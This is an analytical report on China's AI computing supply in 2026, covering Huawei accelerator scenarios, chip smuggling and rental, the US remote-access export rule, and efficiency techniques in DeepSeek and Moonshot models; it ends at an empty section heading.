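The industry leaders' proposal for 2030 is fairly cautious. They want a secure domestic supply chain for 28-nanometre chips, stable production at 14 nanometres and a trial run of a fully domestic 7-nanometre line. Even if China meets all these goals, most of its AI chips in 2030 will probably still be made with ASML's machines.

### How many accelerators could Huawei make in 2030?

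Output in 2030 depends on how many accelerators Huawei makes and how powerful each one is. Small differences in annual growth produce very different totals, as two simple scenarios show.

| | Optimistic | Pessimistic |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in the number of chips after 2026 | 50 per cent a year | none |
| Accelerators made in 2030 | 7.6 million | 1.5 million |
| Typical accelerator in 2030 | Ascend 980, equal to about four H100s | Ascend 960, equal to about one H100 |
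| Total in H100 equivalents | about 30 million | about 1.5 million |

The optimistic total is about a third more than Nvidia's estimated output for 2026. Growth of 50 per cent a year would be slower than Huawei's estimated growth in 2025 and 2026. In the pessimistic scenario, CXMT's yields stay low, foreign memory runs out and Huawei's newer chips arrive late or in small numbers. Weak demand is unlikely to limit production in either scenario. Morgan Stanley thinks China's market for AI computing could reach $96 billion by 2030, according to Inc. Russia.

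The optimistic scenario requires a lot of silicon. An Ascend 980 would have eight times the computing power of a 950, but without EUV, SMIC might fit only about 1.45 times as many transistors on each square millimetre. Unless better designs made up the difference, each accelerator would need 5.5 times as much silicon. Huawei would then need about 130,000 wafers a month, up from about 5,000 in 2026 and equal to over a quarter of SMIC's present total capacity. It would also need far more HBM.

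China may already own enough lithography machines for this. If each wafer needed 60 immersion exposures and the machines ran at half their top speed, about 70 machines, roughly a fifth of those China has imported, could process 130,000 wafers a month. SMIC would have to get machines that now make ordinary chips, add many etching, deposition and inspection tools, and keep everything working. The optimistic scenario therefore depends less on Aishengna's machines than on better yields, enough HBM and continued servicing of the ASML machines.

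## How does a shortage of computing power slow Chinese research?

Huawei cannot make enough accelerators, so Chinese laboratories also use chips that they import, smuggle or rent abroad. All three sources became harder to use in late 2026. A laboratory that serves its users first has only the leftover computing power for experiments, so its research can shrink much faster than its total supply.

### Where China's compute comes from

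Analysts add up different chips by converting them into H100 equivalents. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* divides the number of eight-bit calculations a chip can do per second by the number an H100 can do. This method ignores differences in memory and software. In April 2026 it gave a total of about 2.8 million H100 equivalents. A separate estimate, based on the computing power Chinese models need for training and use, was nearly the same, but ChinaTalk was confident only of the order of magnitude.

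By October the Institute for Progress put the total at 4.6 million H100 equivalents, according to the Russian trade site ServerNews. Some of the increase since April must be real growth, and some probably comes from a difference in method. The institute attributes nearly a quarter of the total to remote access and a fifth to smuggling, which is about 1 million rented and 0.9 million smuggled. The remaining 2.7 million or so are Chinese-made chips and legal imports.

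The smuggling figure is the least certain. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100 equivalents had reached China illegally by the end of 2025. Indictments and press investigations account for nearly 300,000, so the low end is right only if almost nothing escaped notice. The median estimate, 660,000, was about a third of China's compute at the time. Smuggling's share has probably fallen since then because the other sources grew faster.

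Smuggling and renting can overlap. Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, reportedly bought at least $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips, and American authorities are investigating whether it supplied computing power to Chinese customers. A Chinese laboratory could use such chips even if they never entered China. On 23 November the Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six other South-East Asian entities to its Entity List.

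Rented chips matter more to research than their share of China's computing power suggests. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that they make up a fifth of that power but a third of what China can use to train the most advanced models, because they sit in much larger clusters than Chinese-made chips. That third is equivalent to about 1.2 million H100s, roughly as much as Anthropic was using at the end of 2025. Three data centres in Johor, in southern Malaysia, hold nearly all the overseas capacity that Epoch AI tracks at sites linked to Chinese tenants.

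Cluster size matters because the chips training a model have to exchange results constantly. A country with many small data centres can serve users and run small experiments, but it will struggle to train one very large model. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier (2026) estimates that Huawei's AI data centre in Inner Mongolia has 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

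### The chips that Beijing kept out

China could have had more compute in 2026 if its own government had allowed it. In January, under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, US officials began judging applications to export Nvidia's H200 to China case by case instead of refusing them by default. The policy capped exports to China at half of US sales. *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China*, a brief from the think tank IAPS, estimated that this would allow about 890,000 chips. An H200 does as many calculations per second as an H100, so the full quota would have equalled about a fifth of the compute that the Institute for Progress counted in October.

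Few of the Nvidia H200 chips seem to have reached China. The pseudonymous newsletter *Two Can Play at That Game* (Jordamøn, 2026) reports that Chinese customs officers received instructions in January to block them. The United States required the chips to stay in China, while Beijing told companies to buy Nvidia chips only for their overseas operations, so a buyer could not obey both governments. In April the American commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, confirmed that Nvidia had earned nothing from H200 sales to China.

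Mint reports that Beijing wanted companies to buy domestic chips instead of Nvidia's H200s, and that a large number of H200s are said to be in Hong Kong. Beijing could let those chips in to ease the shortage, but it can no longer count on new shipments. Nvidia said in November that it was "no longer shipping" the H200, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs*.

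Losing access to the H200 mainly affects inference, which the chip does best. A Chinese telecoms analyst quoted by Tao says companies that planned to run models on H200s now have to reconsider. They could use Huawei's chips for much of this work. But if a laboratory has to serve users on chips it had reserved for training, its researchers lose compute too.

### The American rule on renting

Until November 2026, Chinese companies could not buy the best American chips but could apparently rent them. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) says that a 2023 rule barred exports to other countries "for an entity" headquartered in China but did not expressly mention rental. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS had advised cloud companies that its rules did not cover providing computing capacity.

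BIS now says the 2023 rule always covered some rentals, such as when a Chinese company used more than half of a data centre's compute. The new rule, RIN 0694-AK50, goes further and applies to any data centre outside the United States that gives companies with a Chinese headquarters or ultimate parent access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance".

A chip's score is the number of trillions of calculations it can do per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each calculation. An H100 does about 1,979 trillion eight-bit calculations per second, so it scores 15,832. Together, 758 H100s exceed the limit. Nvidia's newer B200 scores about 36,000, so 334 of them exceed it.

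Anyone who supplies advanced chips to a data centre over the limit needs a licence. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), operators with chips already installed also need one if they start renting out that much compute to Chinese companies. Linked sites count together, so an operator that rents 300 B200s in Malaysia to a Chinese company is within the limit, but if it adds 100 at a linked site in Indonesia, the total rises to 14.4 million and it needs a licence.

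Under the rule, a chip seller has to find out how the data centre checks its customers and who owns them. If the data centre will not say, BIS presumes that the seller knows of a violation. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that the rule also covers renting computing power to a non-Chinese company that trains models for a Chinese one.

Two other parts of the rule limit supply. Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the recipient is headquartered in the United States. Foundries have fewer ways to show that a chip they make for a Chinese designer is exempt. TSMC and Samsung have paused some shipments to ByteDance, Baidu and Xiaomi until this is resolved, according to a Financial Times report that ChinaTalk cites.

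The rule does not cover data centres inside the United States, so a Chinese company could still rent chips there. It also exempts compute used only for commercial recommender systems, which choose the videos or products a user sees. The company that runs the two largest Johor sites gets 69 per cent of its revenue from a customer with a short-video platform, probably ByteDance. Officials would find it hard to check from outside whether a chip was ranking videos or training a language model.

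The rule's legal basis is also uncertain. BIS had supported a bill to give it power over remote access, which suggests it once thought it needed a new law, but the bill has not passed into law. WilmerHale therefore doubts that BIS has the authority for every part of the rule. A court challenge could weaken the rule, and so could generous licensing, since officials will decide each application case by case.

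### How much compute could China lose?

ChinaTalk measures the rule's effect by how long it delays China in reaching a given level of compute. If China's compute doubled every year and a rule removed a third of it, China would need about seven months of growth to make up the loss.

In ChinaTalk's model, each 10% of rented compute that the rule stops adds a little over a month of delay in compute by the end of 2028. The rule would have to stop about half of the rented compute to cause the six-month delay in the article's title. The model counts only clusters of more than 2,000 chips, and a delay in compute does not mean an equal delay in the quality of AI models.

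If China lost all the computing power it rents, any drop below its current total might be brief. Before the rule came out, the Institute for Progress expected China's total to rise from 4.6 million H100 equivalents to 8.8 million in 2027, including 2.8 million rented ones. Without the rented chips, China would still have 6 million if smuggling and legal imports grow as forecast. The shortage would be worst in the first months of 2027, before new chips replaced the lost ones.

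American compute is also growing, so the ratio between the two countries matters more for the competition. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2 December 2026) compares the compute installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese companies, at home or abroad, under two possible American policies. Under a transactional policy, Washington would let Chinese companies rent American chips through large American cloud companies. Under strict enforcement, it would restrict remote access, stop smuggling and withdraw the H200 licences.

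| American policy | Ratio in 2027 | Ratio in 2030 if China's chip output grows slowly | Ratio in 2030 if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Strict enforcement | 12 | 17 | 5 |

In 2027, strict enforcement doubles the ratio from 6 to 12. By 2030, its effect depends heavily on how well China's factories do. If they do badly, strict enforcement more than triples the ratio compared with the transactional policy. If they do well, strict enforcement raises the ratio only from 3 to 5, which would leave China no further behind than it would be under the transactional policy with factories that do badly.

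Both scenarios require Washington to close the routes for smuggling and unregulated renting, which it has never managed to do. Rhodium Group thinks the most likely outcome is an inconsistent policy between the two, because fear of Chinese retaliation and changing influence in the White House would keep the United States from committing to either. Beijing would meanwhile continue to build its own supply.

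### Why research loses more than its share

In January, Lin Junyang complained about how companies use their compute as well as how much they have. He said OpenAI and others put a huge amount into next-generation research, while at Alibaba "just fulfilling delivery requirements" (ChinaTalk's translation) used most of the company's compute.

Suppose an American laboratory has 100 units of computing power and uses half to serve its users, leaving 50 for research. If a Chinese laboratory has 10 units and its users need 8, only 2 are left for research.

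| | American laboratory | Chinese laboratory | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total compute | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| Serving users | 50 | 8 | 6 |
| Research | 50 | 2 | 25 |

The American laboratory has ten times as much computing power as the Chinese one in total, but 25 times as much for research. The research gap is larger because the American laboratory has half of its computing power left for research, while the Chinese one has only a fifth (10 × 0.5 ÷ 0.2 = 25).

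A small loss of compute can then greatly reduce research. If the Chinese laboratory loses one unit, a tenth of its compute, and keeps serving its users as before, its research compute falls by half and the ratio rises to 50. The effect is the same if serving users takes one more unit, so a popular product can hurt research unless the laboratory can use the revenue to buy more chips. Alibaba's cloud business has this problem. Its revenue grew by 53 per cent in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to Hürriyet Daily News, which also reports a lot of untapped demand from Chinese companies.

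The numbers in the example are invented, but national estimates fit the pattern. The Institute for Progress estimates that the United States has about 16 times as much compute as China for training, according to ServerNews, while Rhodium Group puts the ratio for all compute at 6 or 7. Different methods and the weakness of Chinese-made chips for training may each explain part of the difference.

OpenAI has more than twenty times as much computing power for research as Zhipu, which also fits the pattern. This gap does not confirm Lin's account of the cause, because OpenAI is a much larger company.

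A laboratory can protect its research by raising prices, limiting free use or giving users a smaller model. It can also serve users on Huawei's chips and save its Nvidia chips for training. In the example, moving 3 of the 8 units of user demand to newly bought Chinese chips would raise research compute from 2 units to 5. Chinese companies were already doing some of this before November, which is one reason Lin's description from January may no longer fit every laboratory.

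### What small experiments can miss

Researchers with little compute can either test fewer ideas or test them on smaller models. Pretraining takes roughly six calculations per parameter for each token of text. If the amount of text grows in proportion to the model, the computation grows with the square of the model's size. A laboratory with a twenty-fifth of its rival's research compute could therefore run as many tests only if its models were a fifth as large.

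Lin's team made this choice with its test model of 1.8 billion parameters. By the same rule, one test on a model with 7 billion would have taken as much computing power as 15 on the small one. The shortage was worse for university researchers. Lin recalled that a younger colleague persuaded him to release the small model because many students lacked the resources to experiment on the larger one and needed a model they could use to graduate.

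The American limit on renting chips barely affects tests of this size. If each H100 does 400 trillion useful calculations per second, 758 of them could train a model with 1.8 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens in about an hour. A Chinese company could also rent chips below the limit at several unconnected data centres, as long as it was not the main user of any. But 758 H100s would need about a year to pretrain the larger version of DeepSeek's V4. The limit therefore mainly hinders large training runs and the experiments just before them.

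Those large experiments matter most for ideas that look bad at first, because a laboratory that ran only small tests would abandon them. Suppose a new design is 30 per cent less efficient than the standard one in a small test, but its relative efficiency rises by about 26 per cent with every tenfold increase in compute. It would match the standard design at about 35 times the compute of the small test, and at 10,000 times it would be 1.8 times as efficient.

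Researchers can avoid some of these mistakes by testing an idea at several small sizes and looking at the trend. In this case, the new design would reach 70, 78 and 88 per cent of the standard design's efficiency in tests with 1, 3 and 10 units of compute. That trend might justify continuing. But the three tests use 14 units instead of one, and random variation between runs could hide the trend.

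Limited evidence suggests that real innovations behave this way. In the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, the transformer's advantage grew with scale but was already obvious in small tests, so a laboratory with little compute would have adopted it anyway. Such a laboratory might have missed a design that did slightly worse in small tests, but nobody knows how many such designs exist, because laboratories seldom report the ideas they drop.

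New methods that do well in small tests can also fail at full scale. In January, Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, described how his team dealt with unstable training in its trillion-parameter model, Kimi K2. When a large run fails, a company with plenty of chips can start again, but one that has reserved most of its chips for that run loses months, much as DeepSeek did in 2025.

The final training run takes compute away from exploration. In the earlier example, if a competitive model takes one unit to train, the American laboratory has 49 units left for other research and the Chinese laboratory has one. Real laboratories avoid such an extreme result by training smaller models. Zhipu's final runs took only a slightly larger share of its budget than OpenAI's did, which suggests that it sized its models to fit the compute it had.

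Computing power also affects how quickly researchers learn. The same experiment takes about twice as long on half as many chips, and researchers often need its result before they can plan the next one. If a round of experiments takes one team two weeks and another team four, the first can do 26 rounds in a year and the second 13. A team can run other tests while it waits, but only if it has spare chips.

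### The effects since November

Most reports of damage so far are forecasts. Data centres that were already renting to Chinese companies have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence, so many of the clusters in Malaysia are probably still running. The effect on new capacity came sooner. ChinaTalk reports that in early November, before the rule came out, Oracle cancelled a five-year lease of 100,000 chips to Tencent because American officials had raised concerns. BIS also returned applications from ByteDance and Alibaba for 1.12 million H200s for their own data centres in South-East Asia, without acting on them.

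Banks are also reconsidering plans to finance chips that the Singaporean company Aolani Cloud wanted to buy for ByteDance's use, according to Hindustan Times' *China's AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips*. A rule can therefore reduce supply before officials refuse any licences.

Tencent has given the clearest public warning. Its president, Martin Lau, told analysts on 18 November that the rule "sets everyone back in China" and that training the next Hunyuan models would probably take longer. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said the company's shortage of compute could get worse over the next two years, according to Mint. The shortage is not due to a lack of money, as Alibaba's capital spending rose by 60 per cent in the third quarter, to 50.5 billion yuan ($7.6 billion).

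Lau and Wu had some reason to prepare investors for bad news, but admitting a delay also hurts a listed company. Their statements are better evidence than the anonymous forecasts for Zhipu and Moonshot, which range from a delay of a few months to a gap of more than a year between major releases.

Part of the delay may come from American defences against distillation. Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, expects those defences to affect intermediate releases first, because laboratories use other models' answers mainly in post-training. He told VOA that the limits on remote access would hinder the large pretraining runs for flagship models. If he is right, Chinese companies could keep releasing improved versions of their current models through early 2027 while the next generation is delayed.

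Start-ups are more exposed to the shortage than the large groups. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance are thought to have large stocks of advanced Nvidia chips, and they have priority for the best Chinese ones. DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Zhipu are not profitable, and Mint points out that they have to keep releasing new models to raise money. A delayed model can therefore make it harder to pay for the computing power the next one needs. Ivan Su, an analyst at Morningstar, says that for these companies "stalling out is an existential risk".

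DeepSeek may lose less from the rule than Moonshot. It had just raised about $14 billion, and Hindustan Times reports that it has been training its next flagship model, V5, on Huawei's chips. Alibaba is training its next Qwen models on chips it designed itself. Even if switching chips goes well, it takes engineers away from other research while they adapt their software.

Companies that only build applications have hardly noticed the change. According to The Straits Times, Jia Zijian, the founder of an education technology company, told AFP that few such companies train their own models, and those that do don't need very powerful chips. Model developers were gloomier. Bob Chen, a venture capitalist in Shanghai, called the combination of chip limits and defences against distillation a "total lockdown" in the short term. His online post about the industry's "darkest hour" circulated widely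 before someone took it down.

Chinese companies are already looking for ways around the rule. Industry insiders quoted by Hindustan Times say some are exploring data centres in the United States and Europe through local entities with no obvious ties to China. A consultant told Mint that middlemen might lease compute in Japan or Kazakhstan. These arrangements would be most useful for inference and small experiments, since a customer hiding its identity would struggle to rent a single cluster large enough to train a new flagship model.

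Smuggling has also become riskier. On 30 November Nvidia announced that it had deployed technology to track where its chips are. Chinese companies have built several large clusters in China from smuggled hardware, including Blackwell chips, but the insiders say these fall far short of what training requires.

If the shortage lasts, China could lose researchers as well as the chance to run experiments. An investor in Shanghai told Mint that top engineers might change jobs or leave the country to get more computing power. Moves within China would favour ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, which have the largest stocks of chips. Start-ups would then have fewer people to try the unproven ideas that Yao Shunyu wanted more of.

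## How far can more efficient models make up for scarce chips?

Chinese laboratories can now train and run models with a fraction of the computing power and memory that older designs needed. These savings help the laboratories stay within months of the frontier but can't close the gap in compute on their own, because American laboratories can use most of the same methods.

In January, Lin Junyang suggested that scarcity might help China innovate, and said he suspected that rich laboratories waste GPUs on training things that turn out to be useless. But his 2021 talks with Alibaba's chip team show how hard it is to fit models and chips to each other. The team asked him what models would look like in three years, and Lin replied that he didn't even know whether he would still be at Alibaba. In ChinaTalk's translation, he recalls that neither side understood the other's explanations.

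### Using a fraction of the model

An ordinary model uses all its parameters for every token. A mixture-of-experts model divides most of them into separate blocks, called experts, and a small router picks a few experts for each token. In the larger version of DeepSeek's V4, the router picks six of the 384 experts in each layer, and one additional expert is always active. As a result, V4 uses only 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion parameters per token. A model that used all of them would need about 33 times as much computation, though it would probably also be better.

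A mixture-of-experts design saves computation but not memory, since every expert has to be loaded in case the router picks it. Even at half a byte per parameter, V4 takes up about 800 gigabytes, which requires at least eight of Huawei's Atlas 350 cards. China is short of both processors and high-bandwidth memory, and mixture-of-experts models therefore help more with the processor shortage.

The experts are on different chips, so the chips also have to exchange data, which causes delays. *DeepSeek-V4* describes how DeepSeek hides most of the delay by splitting the experts into waves, so that the chips exchange data for the next wave while they calculate the current one. This made the model run 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast in general use, and up to 1.96 times as fast in tasks where delays matter most.

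Such models can be hard to train. V4's training repeatedly became unstable, and DeepSeek traced the problem to extreme values in the expert layers. It found two remedies but says it doesn't fully understand why they work.

### Handling long texts

A transformer uses a mechanism called attention to relate each token to the ones before it. It keeps data about the earlier tokens in a memory cache, and in the standard design it compares each new token with everything in the cache. If a text becomes ten times as long, the cache grows tenfold and the total number of comparisons grows about a hundredfold. Coding agents may work through hundreds of thousands of tokens, so they can need a great deal of memory and computation.

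V4 alternates between two kinds of attention that use less computation than standard attention. The first merges every four tokens into one entry, scores the entries with a simple index and reads only the 1,024 most relevant. The second merges every 128 tokens into one entry and reads all the entries. Both also read the last 128 tokens in full, so they keep recent details.

In a text of a million tokens, the first kind chooses from 250,000 entries and the second reads about 7,800. The index still has to score all 250,000, but it uses very low-precision arithmetic, so this takes little compute. The table compares DeepSeek's models at a million tokens, using V4's predecessor, V3.2, as the baseline.

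| Model | Total parameters | Parameters used per token | Computation per token | Memory cache |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V3.2 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 100% | 100% |
| V4, larger version | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 27% | 10% |
| V4, smaller version | 284 billion | 13 billion | 10% | 7% |
| V4.1-Flash | 552 billion, plus lookup tables | 8 billion reading, 16 billion writing | no comparable figure | about 2% |

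These savings depend on the length of the text. In a short conversation, attention takes little computation, and the larger V4 probably needs about a third more computation per token than V3.2 because it uses more parameters.

DeepSeek released V4.1-Flash in September 2026. Its first 20 layers process the user's text, and the other 20 get most of the information they use from the twentieth layer's output. Most of the text can therefore skip the second half of the model, so V4.1-Flash uses fewer parameters to process the user's text than to generate a response.

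Its layers also share their caches. Of the 38 layers that look back over the whole text, only four store their own entries, and each entry takes 356 bytes. Three of the four store one entry for every two tokens, and the fourth stores one for every token, so the total is 3 × 178 + 356 = 890 bytes per token. That matches the figure in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*. A million tokens then take up less than one gigabyte. The cache of DeepSeek's first model was 437 times as large per token, so a million tokens would have filled more than three Atlas 350 cards.

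V4.1-Flash has another 196 billion parameters in lookup tables called Engram. The text determines which entries the model will need, so the system can fetch them in advance from ordinary computer memory. This reduces the model's need for high-bandwidth memory, which China struggles to make.

### Smaller numbers

Computers can store a parameter in 16, eight or four bits. Halving the bits doubles the number of parameters that fit in memory but leaves fewer possible values for each. A common four-bit format has only eight sizes (0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6), which can be positive or negative. Each group of numbers is multiplied by a shared scale factor, which lets the format cover very large or very small values. With a scale factor of 0.01, the format rounds 0.027 to 0.03 and 0.052 to 0.06.

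DeepSeek stores each weight in V4's experts in four bits. It rounds the weights during post-training so that the model learns to work with the rounded values. So far this mainly saves memory, because existing chips are no faster at multiplying a four-bit number by an eight-bit one than at multiplying two eight-bit numbers. DeepSeek thinks future chips could do the four-by-eight-bit multiplication a third more efficiently.

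Calculating entirely in four bits would save more, but it requires newer chips. According to ChinaTalk's article *DeepSeek V4*, Nvidia's Blackwell and Rubin chips can do this, but the older Hopper chips, which ChinaTalk believes DeepSeek relies on, cannot. Huawei's Ascend 950 can also do this, but DeepSeek would need to get enough of them.

### Moonshot's optimiser and linear attention

Moonshot has worked on getting models to learn more from each token. During training, a rule called an optimiser adjusts the model's parameters after each batch of text. With common optimisers, a few directions tend to dominate each adjustment. An optimiser called Muon evens them out. It takes an adjustment matrix M = UΣVᵀ, where Σ contains the size of the change in each direction, and replaces it with UVᵀ, which sets every size to 1.

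Doing this exactly would be slow, so Muon repeatedly applies a formula that pushes each size *x* towards 1. The last two rounds in V4's version use 2*x* − 1.5*x*³ + 0.5*x*⁵, which turns 0.9 into about 1.002 in one round.

Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, told the January conference that Muon had doubled his company's token efficiency, according to ChinaTalk. This means a model could learn as much from half the text, which would roughly halve the computation for pretraining. DeepSeek also chose Muon for V4 because the model learned faster and more stably with it. Both companies built on work that other researchers had published in 2024.

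Yang also described Kimi Linear, a design that uses linear attention. Linear attention keeps a fixed-size summary of the text and updates it with each token, instead of keeping a cache that grows with the text. The computation per token stays the same as the text gets longer, but the summary can't keep every detail. Yang said Kimi Linear was six to ten times as fast as full attention and was the first linear attention design to beat it on long tasks. These are the company's own results.

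### Designing models and chips together

Lin hoped that engineers could design the next generation of models and chips together. So far, Chinese laboratories have mostly adapted their models to existing chips.

One exception is HiFloat4, a four-bit number format designed to suit Huawei's Ascend chips. It puts numbers in groups of 64, which matches the 64 pairs of four-bit numbers that an Ascend chip's basic calculating unit can multiply at once. Nvidia's format, NVFP4, uses groups of 16, so the same unit would have to handle four groups and apply more scale factors. *HiFloat4 Format for Language Model Pre-training on Ascend NPUs* (2026) cites an earlier estimate that HiFloat4 cuts power use by about 10 per cent, but the paper's own experiments did not measure power or speed.

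DeepSeek has put more weight on portability. It chose MXFP4, an open standard, for V4's index so that the model could run on as many kinds of chip as possible, even though other formats were more accurate in its tests.

DeepSeek made a similar choice in software when it wrote most of V4's kernels in TileLang, a higher-level language that a compiler can translate for different chips. A kernel is a small program that carries out one operation on a chip. Developers usually write kernels for Nvidia's chips in CUDA, Nvidia's own programming system, and have to rewrite them for other hardware.

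DeepSeek's work on V4 covered Nvidia chips as well as Chinese ones. It matched TileLang's rules to those of Nvidia's compiler so that it could check the new kernels against handwritten CUDA ones. It also tested its method for running experts in waves on both Nvidia and Ascend chips, but released only the CUDA version. A Chinese tech blogger translated in ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4* therefore overstates the case in calling V4 "from top to bottom, a model designed for domestic chips".

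DeepSeek has also published advice for chip designers, which comes closer to what Lin had in mind. When the larger V4 model sends a token to an expert, the chips do 6,144 calculations for every byte they exchange. A link that carries one gigabyte a second can therefore keep up with about 6.1 trillion calculations a second. An Ascend 950PR does about 1,000 trillion eight-bit calculations a second, so by this rule it needs links of only about 160 gigabytes a second. A designer could use the space saved by not building faster links for something else.

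Advice like this could stay useful for years, but the details of a model change too fast for chipmakers to follow. DeepSeek replaced V4's two kinds of attention with a single new one in about five months, while Alibaba's designers took three years to bring out a chip. A chip built around V4's attention would have been out of date before it reached a data centre. Number formats and the balance between computation and communication are safer to design for.

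Adapting to a new chip can also take more time than it saves, as DeepSeek's failed training run in 2025 suggests. 36Kr attributes V4's late release partly to moving the training software from Nvidia to Ascend chips. The gap between Chinese and American models is about seven months, so a delay of several months can cancel out a large gain in efficiency.

### Which chips trained V4 and GLM-5.2?

Reports disagree about how much of DeepSeek's V4 was trained on Huawei's Ascend chips. Tom's Hardware reported that DeepSeek had trained the model on them, and Fortune (2026) reported that DeepSeek had said so itself. According to GDN Online, Huawei said only that its chips were used for some of the training.

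ChinaTalk, by contrast, concluded that V4 still depended on Nvidia for training. In February, before V4's release, an American official said that DeepSeek had used Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which may have violated export controls. According to Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026), the official expected DeepSeek to remove technical signs that it had used American chips. The official's evidence is not public.

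DeepSeek's technical report on V4 does not settle how far efficiency can make up for scarce chips, because it does not name the chips used for pretraining. The Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) points out that the V3 report did name that model's chips, which were 2,048 Nvidia H800s.

The V4 report describes the training software largely in terms of Nvidia's tools and mentions Huawei's Ascend chips only when discussing the test of the expert kernel. DeepSeek therefore probably did most of the pretraining on Nvidia chips, though it is unclear which generation. It may have used Huawei's chips for some of the post-training, which would fit Huawei's own statement. If 36Kr's account is right, DeepSeek may have tried to train V4 on Ascend chips and gone back to Nvidia when that failed, but no public source confirms this.

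The evidence on Zhipu's GLM-5.2 is weaker still. Hong, a reporter at the South Korean site DigitalToday, wrote that Zhipu had trained it without Nvidia chips, but relied on a report by Decrypt, a cryptocurrency news site. FlagOS, an open-source software project, quickly adapted GLM-5.2 to four kinds of Chinese chip, but only for running the finished model, not for training it. Practitioners in Shanghai said in July that training a frontier model still relied largely on Blackwell-class chips, which makes the claim about GLM-5.2 doubtful but not disproven.

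Ascend chips can handle some training. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) reports that 128 Ascend 910C chips post-trained the smaller V4 for 800 steps without becoming unstable. The run used at most 840 million tokens, whereas DeepSeek had pretrained the model on 32 trillion, about 38,000 times as many. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that thousands of these chips could work together for months.

### Do the savings close the gap?

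V4.1-Flash is one example of how fast efficiency can improve. Before post-training, it performed about as well as the larger V4 had five months earlier. Its pretraining should have taken about 45 per cent as much computation as V4's, since it used 16 billion parameters per token on 45 trillion tokens, while V4 used 49 billion on 33 trillion.

At that pace, the compute needed to reach a given level of ability halves every four to five months. A laboratory with a seventh of its rival's compute would have to be about a year ahead in efficiency to train equally good models. This estimate is very rough because it relies on DeepSeek's own comparison of one pair of models.

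No public evidence suggests that any Chinese laboratory is a year ahead in efficiency. The Council on Foreign Relations article describes Chinese laboratories as largely keeping pace with similar improvements at closed American ones. If so, both sides need less compute each year for the same results, and the side with more chips keeps its advantage.

Publishing a method also gives it to competitors. Suppose a laboratory with 10 units of compute becomes four times as efficient. It can then do what previously took 40 units, which brings it much closer to a rival with 100. If the rival adopts the same method, it can do what previously took 400 units and regains its tenfold lead.

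Methods already spread quickly within China. In June, GLM-5.2 reused one index across several attention layers, according to NVIDIA's *GLM-5.2-FP8 Overview*, and V4.1-Flash did something similar in September. American laboratories can read the same papers, and DeepSeek's free expert kernel runs on Nvidia's chips. Chinese laboratories find it harder to learn from American ones, which publish less.

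Some efficiency gains help China more than the United States. HiFloat4 is of little use to a company with Nvidia chips, and smaller caches matter most to a laboratory that is short of high-bandwidth memory. Such methods can reduce the disadvantage of using Chinese hardware. But they only get more out of the chips a laboratory already has, and Huawei is expected to make a quarter as many chips as Nvidia.

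Cheaper models also attract more use. The laboratory in the earlier example had 10 units of compute and needed 8 to serve its users. If it could serve them with 27 per cent as much computation, it would need only about 2 units, leaving about 8 for research instead of 2. But if lower prices led people to use the model nearly four times as much, serving them would again take about 8 units, leaving only 2 for research.

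Agents could easily cause such an increase, because they read a lot of text and can work on one task for hours. Users can also get better answers by letting a model reason for longer. In DeepSeek's tests, V4.1-Flash's average score on eight difficult benchmarks rose from 67 to 76 per cent when it used about 2.5 times as many tokens. Despite the savings, DeepSeek said when it released V4 that a shortage of advanced chips limited how many people could use the larger version.

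The most widely quoted savings are for running a finished model. They also help research, especially reinforcement learning, where a model generates many attempts at each problem. They help much less with pretraining experiments, most of which use shorter texts.

Developing an efficient model can itself take a lot of compute. In the last stage of post-training V4.1-Flash, DeepSeek used distillation to combine the skills of more than 40 of its own models. The small number of parameters that a customer uses doesn't reflect the compute needed to train those models or test the designs that DeepSeek rejected.

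Smaller models also tend to know less. On a test of simple factual questions, the larger V4 answered 58 per cent correctly and the smaller one 34 per cent, even with the most reasoning time. V4.1-Flash scored 74 per cent on a coding benchmark, roughly matching Claude Opus 5, but only 37 per cent on Humanity's Last Exam, where the American model scored 56 per cent. Efficient design has therefore narrowed the gap more in coding than in expert knowledge.

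### Does scarcity lead to better ideas?

Lin would answer that a laboratory with few chips looks for methods that a well-supplied one would never bother to find. Tang Jie reasoned similarly in expecting falling returns to scale to produce a new paradigm.

DeepSeek's history offers some support. It trained V3 on H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China with slower links between chips. Slower links give a company a strong reason to calculate and exchange data at the same time, and V4's method of running experts in waves lets it use them without losing speed. Laboratories outside China have also adopted DeepSeek's earlier memory-saving attention and its form of reinforcement learning that needs less computation, so these methods were not just substitutes for better hardware.

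American companies also have strong reasons to save compute. They spend billions of dollars serving users, so even a small improvement can save them more money than it saves a Chinese start-up. They seldom publish their work on efficiency, so outsiders can't tell how many of DeepSeek's ideas they had already found.

Chip scarcity also gives labs more reason to make a known approach use less compute than to look for a new one, because a more efficient attention mechanism saves compute as soon as it works.

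## Do the tool controls slow China or speed its self-reliance?

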